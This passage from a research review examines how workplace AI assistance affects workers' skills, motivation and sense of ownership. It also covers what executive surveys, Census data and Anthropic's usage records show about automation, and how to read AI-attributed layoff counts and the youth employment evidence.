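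Larger experiments show smaller effects in the same direction. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials with 1,222 people in total. In one, participants solved fraction problems, some with a chatbot that already had the answers. After twelve problems, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more. Those who had used the chatbot solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for the others, and skipped nearly twice as many.

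That trial's screening was flawed. The researchers excluded people who could not solve at least three of the first twelve problems, but weak solvers could pass this test only if they had a chatbot. When the researchers repeated the experiment and screened everybody beforehand, the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, which is the better estimate of the harm. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically reliable.

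In the repeat experiment, 61% of the people with the chatbot said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had a chatbot. The groups had done equally well at the start, but people had again chosen for themselves how to use the chatbot. A quarter of an hour is too short to forget how to subtract fractions, so the losses must come from missed practice or lost patience. Liu and colleagues can only speculate about what months of such use would do.

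How an employer or developer sets up the tool also matters. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a randomised trial of a GPT-4 tutor that Hamsa Bastani and her colleagues ran with about a thousand high-school students. Compared with students who had no AI, those who used the plain version did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that held back direct help prevented much of this harm. The two versions differed only in the instructions and limits around the model, which any organisation could change in the tools it already has.

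Software can also give people feedback on work they do themselves. In another trial described in the same review, 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI system assessed and guided them. Their performance improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a large effect. A call centre could use the same model either to write its operators' apologies or to coach operators in making their own, and the coaching would probably leave them better at apologising.

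The people in these trials were still learning. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) looked at whether experts lose skills they already have. It studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel during an examination. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and after it was introduced. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

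That fall is serious if the software caused it. But the researchers compared two periods, not two randomly chosen groups, so a change in patients or workload could account for some or all of it. Liu and colleagues therefore count the result as correlational. The detection rate may also have fallen because the doctors had come to expect a prompt and paid less attention, rather than because they had become less skilled at looking. Inattention would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

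The call-centre study, by contrast, suggests that AI assistance can leave workers more capable. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that when the assistant failed, agents still resolved problems faster than they had before it was introduced, especially if they had used it for longer and followed its suggestions closely. The agents seem to have learned better ways to answer customers by reading the assistant's good answers. The two studies may disagree because a suggested reply shows an agent what to say, whereas a coloured box around a growth does not show a doctor how to spot the next one. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving both kinds of help to the same workers.

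### How assisted work feels

People can perform better with AI and still enjoy their work less afterwards. In *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*, Braun (2025) reports on four experiments by Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and three co-authors, with about 3,500 participants. Some participants used ChatGPT for a first task, such as a performance review or a Facebook post, and then did a different task alone, while others did both tasks alone. When the first group switched to working alone, their intrinsic motivation fell by 11% and their boredom rose by 20%. Shen and Tamkin note in their review of earlier research that this group's better performance did not carry over to the second task.

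Wu's team think that AI made people feel disconnected from work they did not fully control. A simpler possible explanation is that writing an email feels tedious after watching a chatbot write a performance review in seconds. The tasks were short and had no consequences, so the experiments cannot show whether the feeling lasts until the next morning. The researchers advise employers to alternate assisted and independent tasks. This might preserve skills, but it would also repeat the switch from assisted to independent work that lowered motivation.

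A later experiment tested whether the effects of AI depend on how people use it. According to Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*, researchers gave about 270 professionals in management, communications and human resources a writing task from their own field. They told one group to write unaided, another to develop their ideas with AI, and a third to copy and paste its output. Everyone then did another task alone.

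Copying and pasting AI output reduced people's sense of owning the result by nearly 20%, and their confidence and sense of meaning by nearly 10%. People who worked with AI on their own ideas felt much the same as those who wrote unaided. Those who copied enjoyed the first task more than anyone else and were more satisfied with the result. But when they later had to write for themselves, their satisfaction fell to 21% below that of people who had done so from the start, and their confidence did not recover. An employer who surveyed staff only in the first week of such a system would therefore see the early satisfaction and miss the later drop.

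*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026) compared ways of sharing work between people and AI. In the study, 285 students wrote a 1,000-word story alone and, on another day, a second one with ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model. Some students could only approve or reject the AI's proposals at each stage, from the first idea to the final edit. Others planned the story themselves and had the AI write it, and a third group worked with the AI throughout.

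The students who only gave approval were less satisfied. Their rating of how flexible the process was fell from 5.10 to 4.31 on a seven-point scale, although the change was not reliably different from that in the other groups. One described feeling "super removed from the content of the story". Their stories were also worse than those of students who worked with the AI throughout. The students who only gave approval saved no time compared with the other groups, so in this case the organisation would have gained nothing by having the AI come up with the ideas instead of people.

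Their role resembles the least rewarding of the supervisory jobs, in which staff accept or reject drafts all day. But fiction is a special case. Hosanagar and Ahn accept that merely approving drafts may suit routine tasks that nobody found satisfying anyway. Still, people seem to care who had the idea even when little is at stake. In an experiment by Brookings, an American think tank, with 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands, participants found writing a slogan for a health campaign less meaningful, and put in less effort, when they thought AI had done the creative part.

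Other research suggests that people like AI-assisted work better when they keep a real part in it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites studies in which employees found their work more satisfying and meaningful when they worked with AI as a teammate, took part in decisions and remained accountable for the results. *Too much, too little, or just right?* finds that well-being was highest when people shared a decision with AI to a moderate degree. That finding rests on people's own reports about a single decision, so it does not establish cause and effect.

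Workers' sense of competence also depends on what other people think they do. In *AI in the Workplace*, Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026) asked 24 workers to imagine their jobs with AI. Doctors and IT staff expected better hours but less respect, because others would assume AI did most of the work. Waiters and bar staff expected no improvement in their hours but thought working with AI would raise their status.

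### The optimism of heavy delegators

Anthropic found that people who handed more of their work to AI were less pessimistic than those who handed over less, the opposite of what we would expect if handing over work made people feel useless. In April 2026 it began a survey of people who use Claude, and it linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to a sample of their sessions from mid-May to early June. It counted a session as automated if the user gave an instruction and contributed little else, and calculated the share of each person's sessions that were automated.

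The survey asked how people expected AI to affect six aspects of their work over the next year: pay, job security, the chance of finding another job, meaning, autonomy and contact with other people. People with more automated sessions were more optimistic about all six, most clearly about pay and finding another job. Across the whole sample, 68% said they learned more with AI and 57% said it had made their skills more valuable. Heavy delegators were more likely than others to say their skills had gained value, and about as likely to say they were learning more.

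This is useful evidence about an attitude, because Anthropic could compare what people said with what they did, but it is much weaker evidence about skill. Nobody tested the respondents, and Anthropic acknowledges that people's skills can erode while they report learning more. Self-reports can still be informative. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the programmers who had AI rated their learning lower than the others did, and they had in fact learned less. But a manager who has learned a great deal about directing an agent may truthfully report learning more while becoming worse at the work the agent now does.

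The sample is also unusual. Anthropic surveyed only users of its own product, Claude, and left anyone with fewer than five sessions out of the analysis. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and another 23% were managers. Only 12% were women, who delegated less than men even in similar occupations. Enthusiasm for AI could lead people both to delegate more and to expect good things from it. The pattern held when Anthropic controlled for how long each person had used Claude, but early adoption is only a rough measure of enthusiasm.

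Respondents were more optimistic about their own jobs than about those of junior colleagues. One in ten thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, while more than a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%. Optimism about delegation is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier survey, in which the people whose work had sped up most were more worried about their jobs. A freelance programmer who delegates may take on more clients, but a clerk who processes files faster may only show the employer that it needs fewer clerks.

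### Choosing to delegate and being told to

Most of the people in the Anthropic survey probably decided for themselves what to give to Claude, whereas the students who could only approve the AI's stories and the professionals who had to copy and paste were following instructions. Self-determination theory would predict that delegation feels good when people choose it and bad when someone imposes it, but these studies cannot confirm that because they differ in so many other ways. For example, the survey covered people's expectations for their careers, while the experiments covered a piece of writing they had just finished.

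People who are free to choose what work they hand over to AI are selective. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, surveyed 448 developers at Microsoft about how much they would leave to AI. Most accepted that AI could produce work under their oversight. They were least willing to hand over design, work with other people, and tasks they saw as part of who they were. They were also less willing to let AI act on their behalf when they were accountable for the task, but more willing to let it make decisions when the task was more demanding. An overloaded developer may therefore give up decisions they would have kept with a lighter workload, and an employer can cause this without ordering it.

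Letting people choose how to use AI also seems to do little to protect their skills. In the trials by Shen and Tamkin and by Liu and colleagues, participants decided what to ask, and many asked for the answer and learned less. What they learned appears to depend on how they used the AI, regardless of who decided. A firm that required trainees to attempt each problem before consulting the assistant would restrict their autonomy but might leave them more capable. People want both autonomy and skill from augmentation, and letting staff use AI however they like does not resolve the conflict between the two.

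The closest thing to a direct test of letting workers choose whether to use AI took place at a Chinese online education company. Its sales staff matched prospective students with teachers for a trial class. The company had given them an AI tool that suggested a teacher, but they used it for only about 20% of students, mostly those who seemed unlikely to enrol. CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?* describes how researchers divided 171 of the staff into three groups for three weeks. One group had to use the tool, another could not use it, and the third could choose.

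The tool did about as well as people at turning prospects into customers, and it saved effort. After the three-week trial, staff who had been required to use it kept using it almost 16% more than the control group, according to Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI*, an article by one of the researchers. Those whose sales had risen most during the trial used it most afterwards, which suggests that they had learned how good the tool was and not merely formed a habit.

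The experiment is good evidence that a short compulsory trial can correct a prejudice against software, but it does not support the broader advice in the Imperial article's title. The staff could again choose whether to use the software after three weeks, while many employers who require AI have no plan to restore that choice. The published accounts also do not report whether the staff felt less autonomous or became worse at choosing teachers without the software. Xinyu Cao of CUHK, another of the researchers, warns that resistance may grow if employees feel pressured without knowing why.

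None of these studies compares workers who choose what to delegate with workers who are told what to delegate, while keeping the delegated work the same. An insurer could do so with its claims clerks. Half would decide which files to give to the AI, and each would be paired with a colleague who had to hand over the same kinds of file in the same proportions, so that the two differed only in who had decided. After six months, the insurer could ask all the clerks how much control they felt they had, and have them settle a set of difficult claims without the AI.

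## What firms say they want from AI and how they use it

An insurer has reason to study how delegating work to AI affects its claims clerks only if it plans to keep them. Evidence of employers' intentions comes mainly from surveys of executives and from AI companies' records of how customers use their products. Executives know their own plans, but they may give the reasons that sound best. Usage records show how much of a task people hand to AI, but not who did the task before or whether that person still has a job.

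Most executives say AI has hardly changed how many people they employ, and most American firms that use it say it only helps staff with their tasks. But usage records show that people who chat with an AI model hand over the whole task in nearly half of their conversations, and businesses that build a model into their own software do so even more often.

### Why firms buy AI

The most detailed evidence on why firms invest in AI comes from Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they surveyed nearly 750 financial executives at American firms, most of them chief financial officers. The median firm had 118 employees, and 22% of firms had at least 500. Executives whose firms had invested in AI rated nine possible reasons for doing so from 0 (not a reason) to 4 (extremely important). The table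 gives the average ratings.

| Reason for investing in AI | All firms | 500 or more employees | Fewer than 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving production efficiency | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Improving labour productivity | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Better decisions and management | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Reaching or serving customers | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| New or better products | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Developing workers' skills | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
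| Reducing labour costs | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Reducing other costs | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Upgrading equipment and systems | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

These averages do not show what share of firms had each motive. An average of 2.0 for labour costs could mean that every firm rated them moderately important, or that half rated them extremely important and half not important at all.

Baslandze and colleagues conclude that firms currently want AI to raise productivity, not to shrink the workforce, but their questions don't clearly separate the two aims. The questionnaire gave automation as an example of production efficiency, the top-rated reason. Labour productivity is output per worker, which a firm can raise by producing more with the same staff or the same amount with fewer. An executive who planned to replace half the clerks could truthfully have rated both production efficiency and labour productivity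 a 4, and labour costs lower. The difference between large and small firms is more informative, because both groups could equally have chosen the more flattering answer, and large firms still gave labour costs more weight.

The researchers also compared firms' motives with their results. They measured productivity as the effect on revenue that executives attributed to AI, minus its effect on employment. By this measure, the average gain in 2025 was 0.6%. Among firms that had invested in AI, those that rated new or better products as a very or extremely important motive gained 0.8 percentage points more than the rest in 2025 and expected to gain 1.2 points more in 2026, after allowing for sector and other motives. The differences were almost the same for firms that rated reaching customers as highly. Firms that rated reducing labour costs highly did not gain reliably more than the others.

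This suggests that firms' early financial gains from AI do not come from cutting labour costs, but it does not show that augmentation is profitable. A chatbot that answers customers at midnight counts as better service, but it may also replace night-shift workers. The link with reaching customers also weakens when the analysis gives larger firms more weight, and labour savings may take longer to appear than extra sales.

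### What executives expect to happen to jobs

The executives reported that AI had almost no effect on employment in 2025, and they expected a small reduction in 2026. Baslandze and colleagues weighted the answers to match the American economy and put the expected fall at just under 0.4%, or about 502,000 jobs, with a margin of error from 78,000 to 925,000. Firms with at least 500 employees expected to cut 0.7% of jobs because of AI, while smaller ones expected a very slight increase. Baslandze and colleagues suggest that this is because large firms have more employees who each do one narrow task, which software can take over more easily, and have more to gain from a lower wage bill.

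Half of the firms said AI would not replace any roles, while 44% described roles that it would. Executives described AI as replacing office and administrative work about twice as often as improving it. For management, they mentioned improvement about seven times as often as replacement. They may be right that AI complements managers, but they are managers themselves, and few people would say that AI will replace their own job.

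Executives expected routine clerical workers' share of their staff to fall by 2.2 percentage points by 2028 and skilled technical workers' share to rise by 1.4 points. Most of the expected clerical losses were at large firms, while the expected technical growth was mainly at small ones. A clerk who lost a job at a large firm and retrained for technical work would therefore probably also have to move to a smaller employer.

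*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia at roughly the same time. The Bank of England and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, helped run the survey in their countries. More than 90% of executives said AI had not affected employment at their firm in the past three years, and 89% saw no effect on productivity.

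Executives expected larger effects over the next three years: on average, a 1.4% rise in productivity, a 0.8% rise in output and a 0.7% fall in employment. That fall would amount to about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. The researchers define productivity as sales per employee, so the gain roughly equals the growth in output plus the fall in employment. On average, executives planned to take a little over half of the gain as extra output and the rest as a smaller workforce.

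American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to *raise* employment at their firm by 0.5%. The comparison is rough because the executives' average covers four countries, not just the United States. American workers gave bleaker answers in the Groundwork Collaborative survey, but it asked about work in general, and people are often more hopeful about their own workplace.

Executives are better placed than employees to know a firm's plans, and chief financial officers' forecasts of their firms' sales and wages have usually been close to the outcome. But executives have no such record of forecasting AI's effects. Those in the four-country survey used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and the systems have improved a great deal since they answered. If they are still right that AI will reduce employment, many employees expect their employer to add jobs when it is planning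 to cut them. These employees have little reason to press for safeguards while the firm still needs their work.

### What official statistics count

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. Between 17% and 20% said yes from December 2025 to early May 2026 (Census Bureau, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*). By early October the figure was 24.6% (the consultancy Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). Among businesses with at least 250 employees it was about 41% (chart in Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). These rates are far below the 69% in the four-country survey, partly because the Bureau's survey covers all businesses with employees, most of which are tiny.

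Between November 2025 and February 2026, the bureau added questions about how firms used AI. About 117,000 businesses responded, roughly 10% of those it approached. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 66% of firms using AI used it only to augment workers' tasks, and 91% used it at least partly for that. Most firms that used AI to replace tasks had replaced only a few.

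*AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports that AI now does tasks employees used to do at 10% of firms that use AI. This is well below the third of firms that use AI to do something other than augment employees' work, but that third includes firms that use AI for entirely new tasks, and the two figures may not cover exactly the same firms.

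The bureau also asked firms how AI had affected total employment over the previous six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 2.3% said employment had increased, 2.0% said it had decreased, and 95.7% saw no change. Firms gave much the same answers two years earlier, when far fewer used AI.

A count of firms can hide a loss of jobs. If ten shops each hire one person and one bank dismisses 500, ten firms report an increase and one reports a decrease. Tabarrok notes that the answers were similar for firms of different sizes, which makes a large hidden loss less likely. Still, the figures predate most of this year's growth in AI use.

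According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, firms that had built AI into more of their business functions, or had invested more in using it, were more likely to report job cuts. After controlling for these factors, there was no significant link between cuts and employees' use of AI for their own tasks. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the distinction between giving staff a tool, which a firm can do without deciding anything about its workforce, and redesigning a process so that it needs fewer people.

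The question about total employment also misses jobs that a firm never creates. An insurer that handles 20% more claims without hiring anyone can truthfully report no change in employment. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found few layoffs but reduced hiring. Neely's *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, while only two described somebody losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reduction came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed, and about a third came from not replacing people who resigned.

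At one company, an AI agent took over checking whether documents met the rules for approval, and the company reduced its planned hiring of reviewers by more than 90%. A second company saw no need for junior analysts once its executives could get answers from the databases without help. Anthropic interviewed its own customers, who are likely to be further ahead with AI than most firms, so the two-thirds figure is weak evidence about employers in general. But the interviews show how a firm can choose to save labour and still appear among the 96% that report no change. The people who lose out from a hiring freeze are applicants, who have no say inside the firm. As Neely points out, a freeze needs no announcement or consultation, and nobody is in a position to object.

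### Why surveys of executives conflict

Headlines about executives' plans often contradict each other. In June 2026, *CEOs planning job cuts* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported that 99% of leaders surveyed by the consultancy Mercer expected AI-driven layoffs at their companies within two years. In August, *Most business leaders expect AI to grow workforces, not shrink them* (Tilo, 2026) reported that 61% of leaders surveyed by the property services firm JLL expected their workforce to grow. The table lists these two surveys alongside the academic ones.

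| Survey | Who answered | What they expected | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercer, reported by Nordqvist | 825 senior executives and 1,650 human resources leaders in 16 countries | 99% expected AI-driven layoffs within two years | A consultancy that advises employers on their workforce |
| JLL, reported by Tilo | More than 2,200 senior executives and corporate property managers in 21 countries | 61% expected a larger workforce in three to five years, and 39% a smaller one | A company that manages and lets commercial property |
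| Baslandze and colleagues | Nearly 750 financial executives in the United States | A fall of just under 0.4% in jobs during 2026 because of AI | Academics and two Federal Reserve banks |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries | A fall of 0.7% in jobs over three years because of AI | Academics working with central banks |

The first two results can both be true of the same company, because Mercer's figure concerns whether any layoffs will happen, JLL's concerns the balance of all hiring and departures, and the two cover different future periods. Suppose a firm with 1,000 employees plans to dismiss 20 clerks next year because of AI, and to hire 60 engineers and salespeople by 2030 because it is opening new branches. Its head of human resources would tell Mercer to expect layoffs, while its property manager would tell JLL to expect growth. Its finance chief,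 if asked how AI alone would change employment, would predict a 2% fall.

The answers a survey offers also affect its results. JLL's two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no category for firms that expect to stay the same size. Mercer's 99% has a different weakness, because a question that almost everyone answers the same way can't be used to distinguish a company that will cut five jobs from one that will cut five thousand.

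Small changes in wording can greatly change the results of even a careful survey. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10% said they did. When it asked instead about use in "any business function", the share rose to about 18%.

Differences in wording do not fully explain the gap between the surveys. Half of the firms surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues said that AI would replace no roles, which is hard to square with near-universal layoffs. Much of the gap probably comes from the samples, because a company has to be fairly large before it employs a human resources leader, and large firms are the ones that expect cuts.

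The sponsors may also have influenced the survey questions and the choice of results to emphasise. JLL earns more when companies need offices, and it used its survey to recommend flexible leases and satellite offices. Mercer sells advice to companies that are reorganising their staff. These interests don't make the answers false, but estimates of how many jobs AI will add or remove are better evidence than answers about whether change is coming. Based on those estimates, executives expect AI to reduce employment slightly, mostly at large firms.

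### How Anthropic sorts conversations

Usage records avoid the problem of what executives choose to say. Anthropic regularly publishes an analysis of how people use Claude, called the Economic Index. It assigns each conversation to one of five patterns:

- **Directive:** the user gives Claude a task, such as translating a document, and Claude completes it with little further exchange.
- **Feedback loop:** the user gives Claude a task and then asks for corrections, for example by telling it to edit an email and then to make it more casual.
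- **Task iteration:** the user and Claude develop a piece of work together.
- **Validation:** the user asks for feedback on work they have done.
- **Learning:** the user asks for an explanation.

Anthropic counts the first two as automation and the other three as augmentation. The boundary is sometimes unclear, since someone who asks for a third revision of an email could be in a feedback loop or iterating on a task. More importantly, these labels describe how much the user contributes to the conversation. Researchers cannot tell from a chat log whether a person used to do the task, so they cannot use it to identify automation in the usual sense.

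### How the shares have changed

In January 2025, augmentation accounted for 56% of conversations on Claude.ai, the website where people chat with Claude, and automation for 41%. By August, automation was slightly ahead, at about 49% to 47%. Directive conversations alone had risen from 27% to 39% of the total, which looked like evidence that people delegate more as models improve.

The trend then partly reversed. In its January report, Anthropic (2026) found that augmentation had returned to 52% in November 2025 and automation had fallen to 45%. It suggested that new features, such as a memory of earlier conversations, might have encouraged people to work with Claude more closely. It still thought the underlying trend was towards automation, because automation's share was higher than at the start of 2025. Its next report (Anthropic, 2026) covered a week in February 2026 and found another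 slight rise in augmentation. People who had used Claude for at least six months were also less likely than newer users to hand over whole tasks, although early adopters may differ from people who joined later.

Companies can also connect their own software to Claude through its application programming interface (API). A retailer's system might send it every customer complaint and receive a drafted reply, with no employee typing anything. In its first analysis of this traffic, published in September, Anthropic (2025) found that 77% was automated and 12% was augmented, according to Landymore in *Bot In Business*. The 77% is a share of traffic, not of businesses as Landymore describes it, so a few companies that send millions of requests could account for much of it.

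Automation still dominated API use in November 2025. Office and administrative tasks had grown to 13% of API traffic, which fits the finance executives' expectation that clerical work would shrink first. By February 2026, the automated share had fallen sharply. This does not necessarily mean that businesses were delegating less, because the mix of work had changed as programmers moved from Claude.ai to Claude Code, which does much of its work through the API.

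Moving coding tasks from Claude.ai to the API could lower the API's automated share even if those tasks became more automated. Suppose 77 of 100 API tasks are automated, and 100 coding tasks then move over from Claude.ai. If the number of automated tasks among them rises from 40 to 65 with the move, the API's automated share still falls from 77% to 71%. Anthropic found that coding was moving from augmented use on Claude.ai to more automated use in the API, so this shift probably explains part of the actual fall.

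In its next report, which introduced the user survey that linked delegation with optimism, Anthropic rated how much Claude decides for itself in different products on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork, another Anthropic product, for 26 of 31 kinds of output. About two-thirds of the average difference arose because people delegated more of the same task in Claude Code, and the rest because they used the products for different things. For example, people writing a blog post typically went through 13 rounds with Claude in chat or Cowork, but gave a single instruction in Claude Code.

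The gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model, so the gap depends heavily on the product. Employers usually choose which product their staff use. A company that moves its writers from a chat window to an agent may change how much they contribute to each article without telling them to contribute less.

Anthropic last updated the Economic Index dashboard in June 2026, and more capable models have appeared since. The shares cover only Anthropic's customers, who use Claude for programming far more than for any other kind of work.

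### Why an automated conversation is not a job cut

Suppose a purchasing officer receives a letter in Portuguese and asks Claude to translate it. Anthropic would log one automated conversation, regardless of how the translation affected anyone's work. If the officer used to guess at such letters with a dictionary, nobody has lost work, and the officer can now deal with more suppliers. If the firm used to send them to a freelance translator, the freelancer has lost a fee, but no employer will report a job cut. If the firm had a translator on staff, it might give that person more difficult contracts to translate or cut the job.

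The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. An editor who works through 13 rounds with Claude on every article appears in the records as an augmented worker. But if this augmentation lets the editor produce as much as three people did, the publisher may dismiss the other two.

Usage data can still help show which jobs might change and how. Anthropic estimated what would remain of various occupations if people no longer did the tasks that Claude already performs. Travel agents would lose complicated planning and keep ticket sales and payments, while property managers would lose bookkeeping and keep negotiations. The same amount of delegation to AI could therefore make one occupation less skilled and another more skilled, assuming that employers kept the workers and did not reassign tasks.

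Anthropic's workforce shows that a firm can delegate a lot of work to AI without cutting jobs to match. By August 2026, its AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee, according to Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. If each of those hours had replaced an hour of human work, the company would have needed only a seventh of the people otherwise needed for its output. Instead, employees each wrote more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts. The agents produced so much that even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read it all, and some began building tools to keep track of it. The company was still hiring, but a smaller share of its technical vacancies was for junior staff.

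## What job cuts attributed to AI show

Anthropic kept hiring as its agents took on more work, but other employers have dismissed people and given AI as the reason. Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 of these layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They included only cuts that companies announced and attributed to AI. The count therefore records employers' stated reasons. It doesn't show whether AI went on to do the work, and if AI didn't, the remaining staff probably had to.

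### How large the count is

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find new jobs, publishes a similar count every month. 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, puts the firm's total from 2023 to November 2026 at 214,218 cuts, including 20,992 in November. Challenger's total to the end of October was therefore about 7% below Goldman's. Both counts rely on employers' explanations, so their similarity doesn't confirm that AI caused the cuts.

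Challenger's totals for the same 42 months add up to about 2.97 million announced cuts for all reasons, including 617,189 in the first ten months of 2026 (Blake, 2026, *List of companies laying off employees in December*). Goldman's figure is about 7% of the 2.97 million. But most layoffs never reach the news. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has typically recorded around 1.7 million layoffs and discharges a month in recent years, which would come to roughly 70 million over the period. AI-attributed cuts would be about 0.3% of these. The 70 million includes people fired for poor performance and seasonal staff whose jobs ended, so it greatly exceeds the number of jobs permanently lost.

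The monthly figures also swing too sharply to reflect changes in what AI can do. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total. In October they blamed it for 1,265, or 3%, and in November for 28%. A few large companies can move the total by announcing a reorganisation, and the companies involved change. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said that consumer goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were now citing AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

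Some announcements describe cuts that are years away. Procter & Gamble said in November that by 2030 it would cut 20% to 30% of the workforce that makes and delivers its products, as Blumenfeld (2026) notes in *Challenger Report*. A company can abandon such a plan, or carry it out by not replacing people who retire.

### Why the count can be too high

Executives have a reason to attribute job cuts to AI even when something else caused them. Investors are likely to respond better to an executive who says AI has made the company so efficient that it needs fewer workers than to one who admits hiring too many people in 2021. The think tank CEPS has called for an end to this kind of excuse, which it terms "techwashing".

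Employers cited AI for 112,713 job cuts in the first seven months of 2026, more than twice the number for all of 2025, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market analytics firm Lightcast, told the publication that labour data did not show mass replacement of workers.

Total announced job cuts fell by 41% between the first eleven months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, while cuts attributed to AI rose by 160%. Much of the overall fall came from government, where cuts dropped by 92%, but cuts elsewhere also fell by roughly a quarter. Some employers may have started to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, but the figures would look the same if AI had caused more layoffs in a year when other causes eased.

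Companies can also cut jobs because of AI even if it doesn't do the work of the people they dismiss. Andy Challenger has argued that companies are moving money from certain roles to AI, whether or not AI replaces the people in them. A software company that dismissed a hundred analysts to help pay for a data centre could truthfully name AI as the reason, even though the analysts' work would still need doing.

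### Why the count can be too low

Goldman's method leaves out hiring freezes, vacancies that a company never advertises, and teams that shrink as people resign. These may matter more than layoffs, as they did at the companies Anthropic interviewed.

Counts of announced job cuts also leave out freelancers, because a client can stop using them without announcing anything. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) describes earlier research by Stevens on companies that relied heavily on online freelance marketplaces before ChatGPT appeared. These companies later adopted AI more intensively and spent less on freelancers. For each dollar they cut from freelance work, they spent about three cents more on AI. A freelancer who charges $1,000 can hardly compete by offering a discount if the client expects to spend $30 on software instead.

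Employers may also delay cuts until they have another explanation. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Joseph Briggs of Goldman found companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. A company that dismissed clerks in a recession could blame the recession, and the count of job cuts attributed to AI would then omit those layoffs, even if software had made it possible to manage without the clerks.

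In June 2026 Goldman used a model to estimate the wider effect of AI at a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries, more than twice the average of 5,000 AI-attributed layoffs a month. In August it still considered the effect limited to a narrow set of industries and workers. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that by late October a Goldman memo described the effect as visible in finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

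### Young people whom employers did not hire

The best-known evidence on hiring is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 study by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used records from the payroll company ADP to follow workers of different ages in occupations with more or less exposure to AI. An occupation is exposed if AI could do many of its tasks. By late 2025, they estimated that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by about 16% relative to the least exposed. An August 2026 update put this group's employment about 19% below where it would otherwise have been, according to *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026).

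The estimate compares occupations within the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that hits all of a firm's young staff equally, such as a bad year for sales. Because the comparison is relative, a 19% gap does not necessarily mean a 19% fall in employment. If the number of young programmers at a firm fell by 10% while the number of young maintenance staff rose by 11%, the gap would be about 19%.

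The economists also grouped occupations by how people used AI. Young workers' employment fell where people mainly used it to automate tasks, but did not fall in the same way where they mainly used it to augment their work. This is some of the best evidence that the kind of use matters for jobs. But the economists relied on Anthropic's classification of conversations with Claude, so they could not identify which employers chose to save labour and which chose to extend what their staff could do.

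Critics have proposed other causes, noting that interest rates were rising when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and that technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. The Stanford team replied that the pattern remained when they left out technology firms and computing jobs. Comparing workers within a firm does not fully rule out the effect of interest rates, because a firm may stop a new software project when borrowing is expensive but still need to maintain its building.

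The measures of exposure to AI are another weakness. Kharazian and colleagues cite a comparison of seven measures, which gave conflicting estimates of how exposed particular occupations were. They also point out that exposure is measured by occupation, not by employer, so two firms with identical staff get the same score even if only one has bought AI. The Stanford study is strong evidence that young people in certain occupations have fallen behind, but weaker evidence that their employers' use of AI is the reason.

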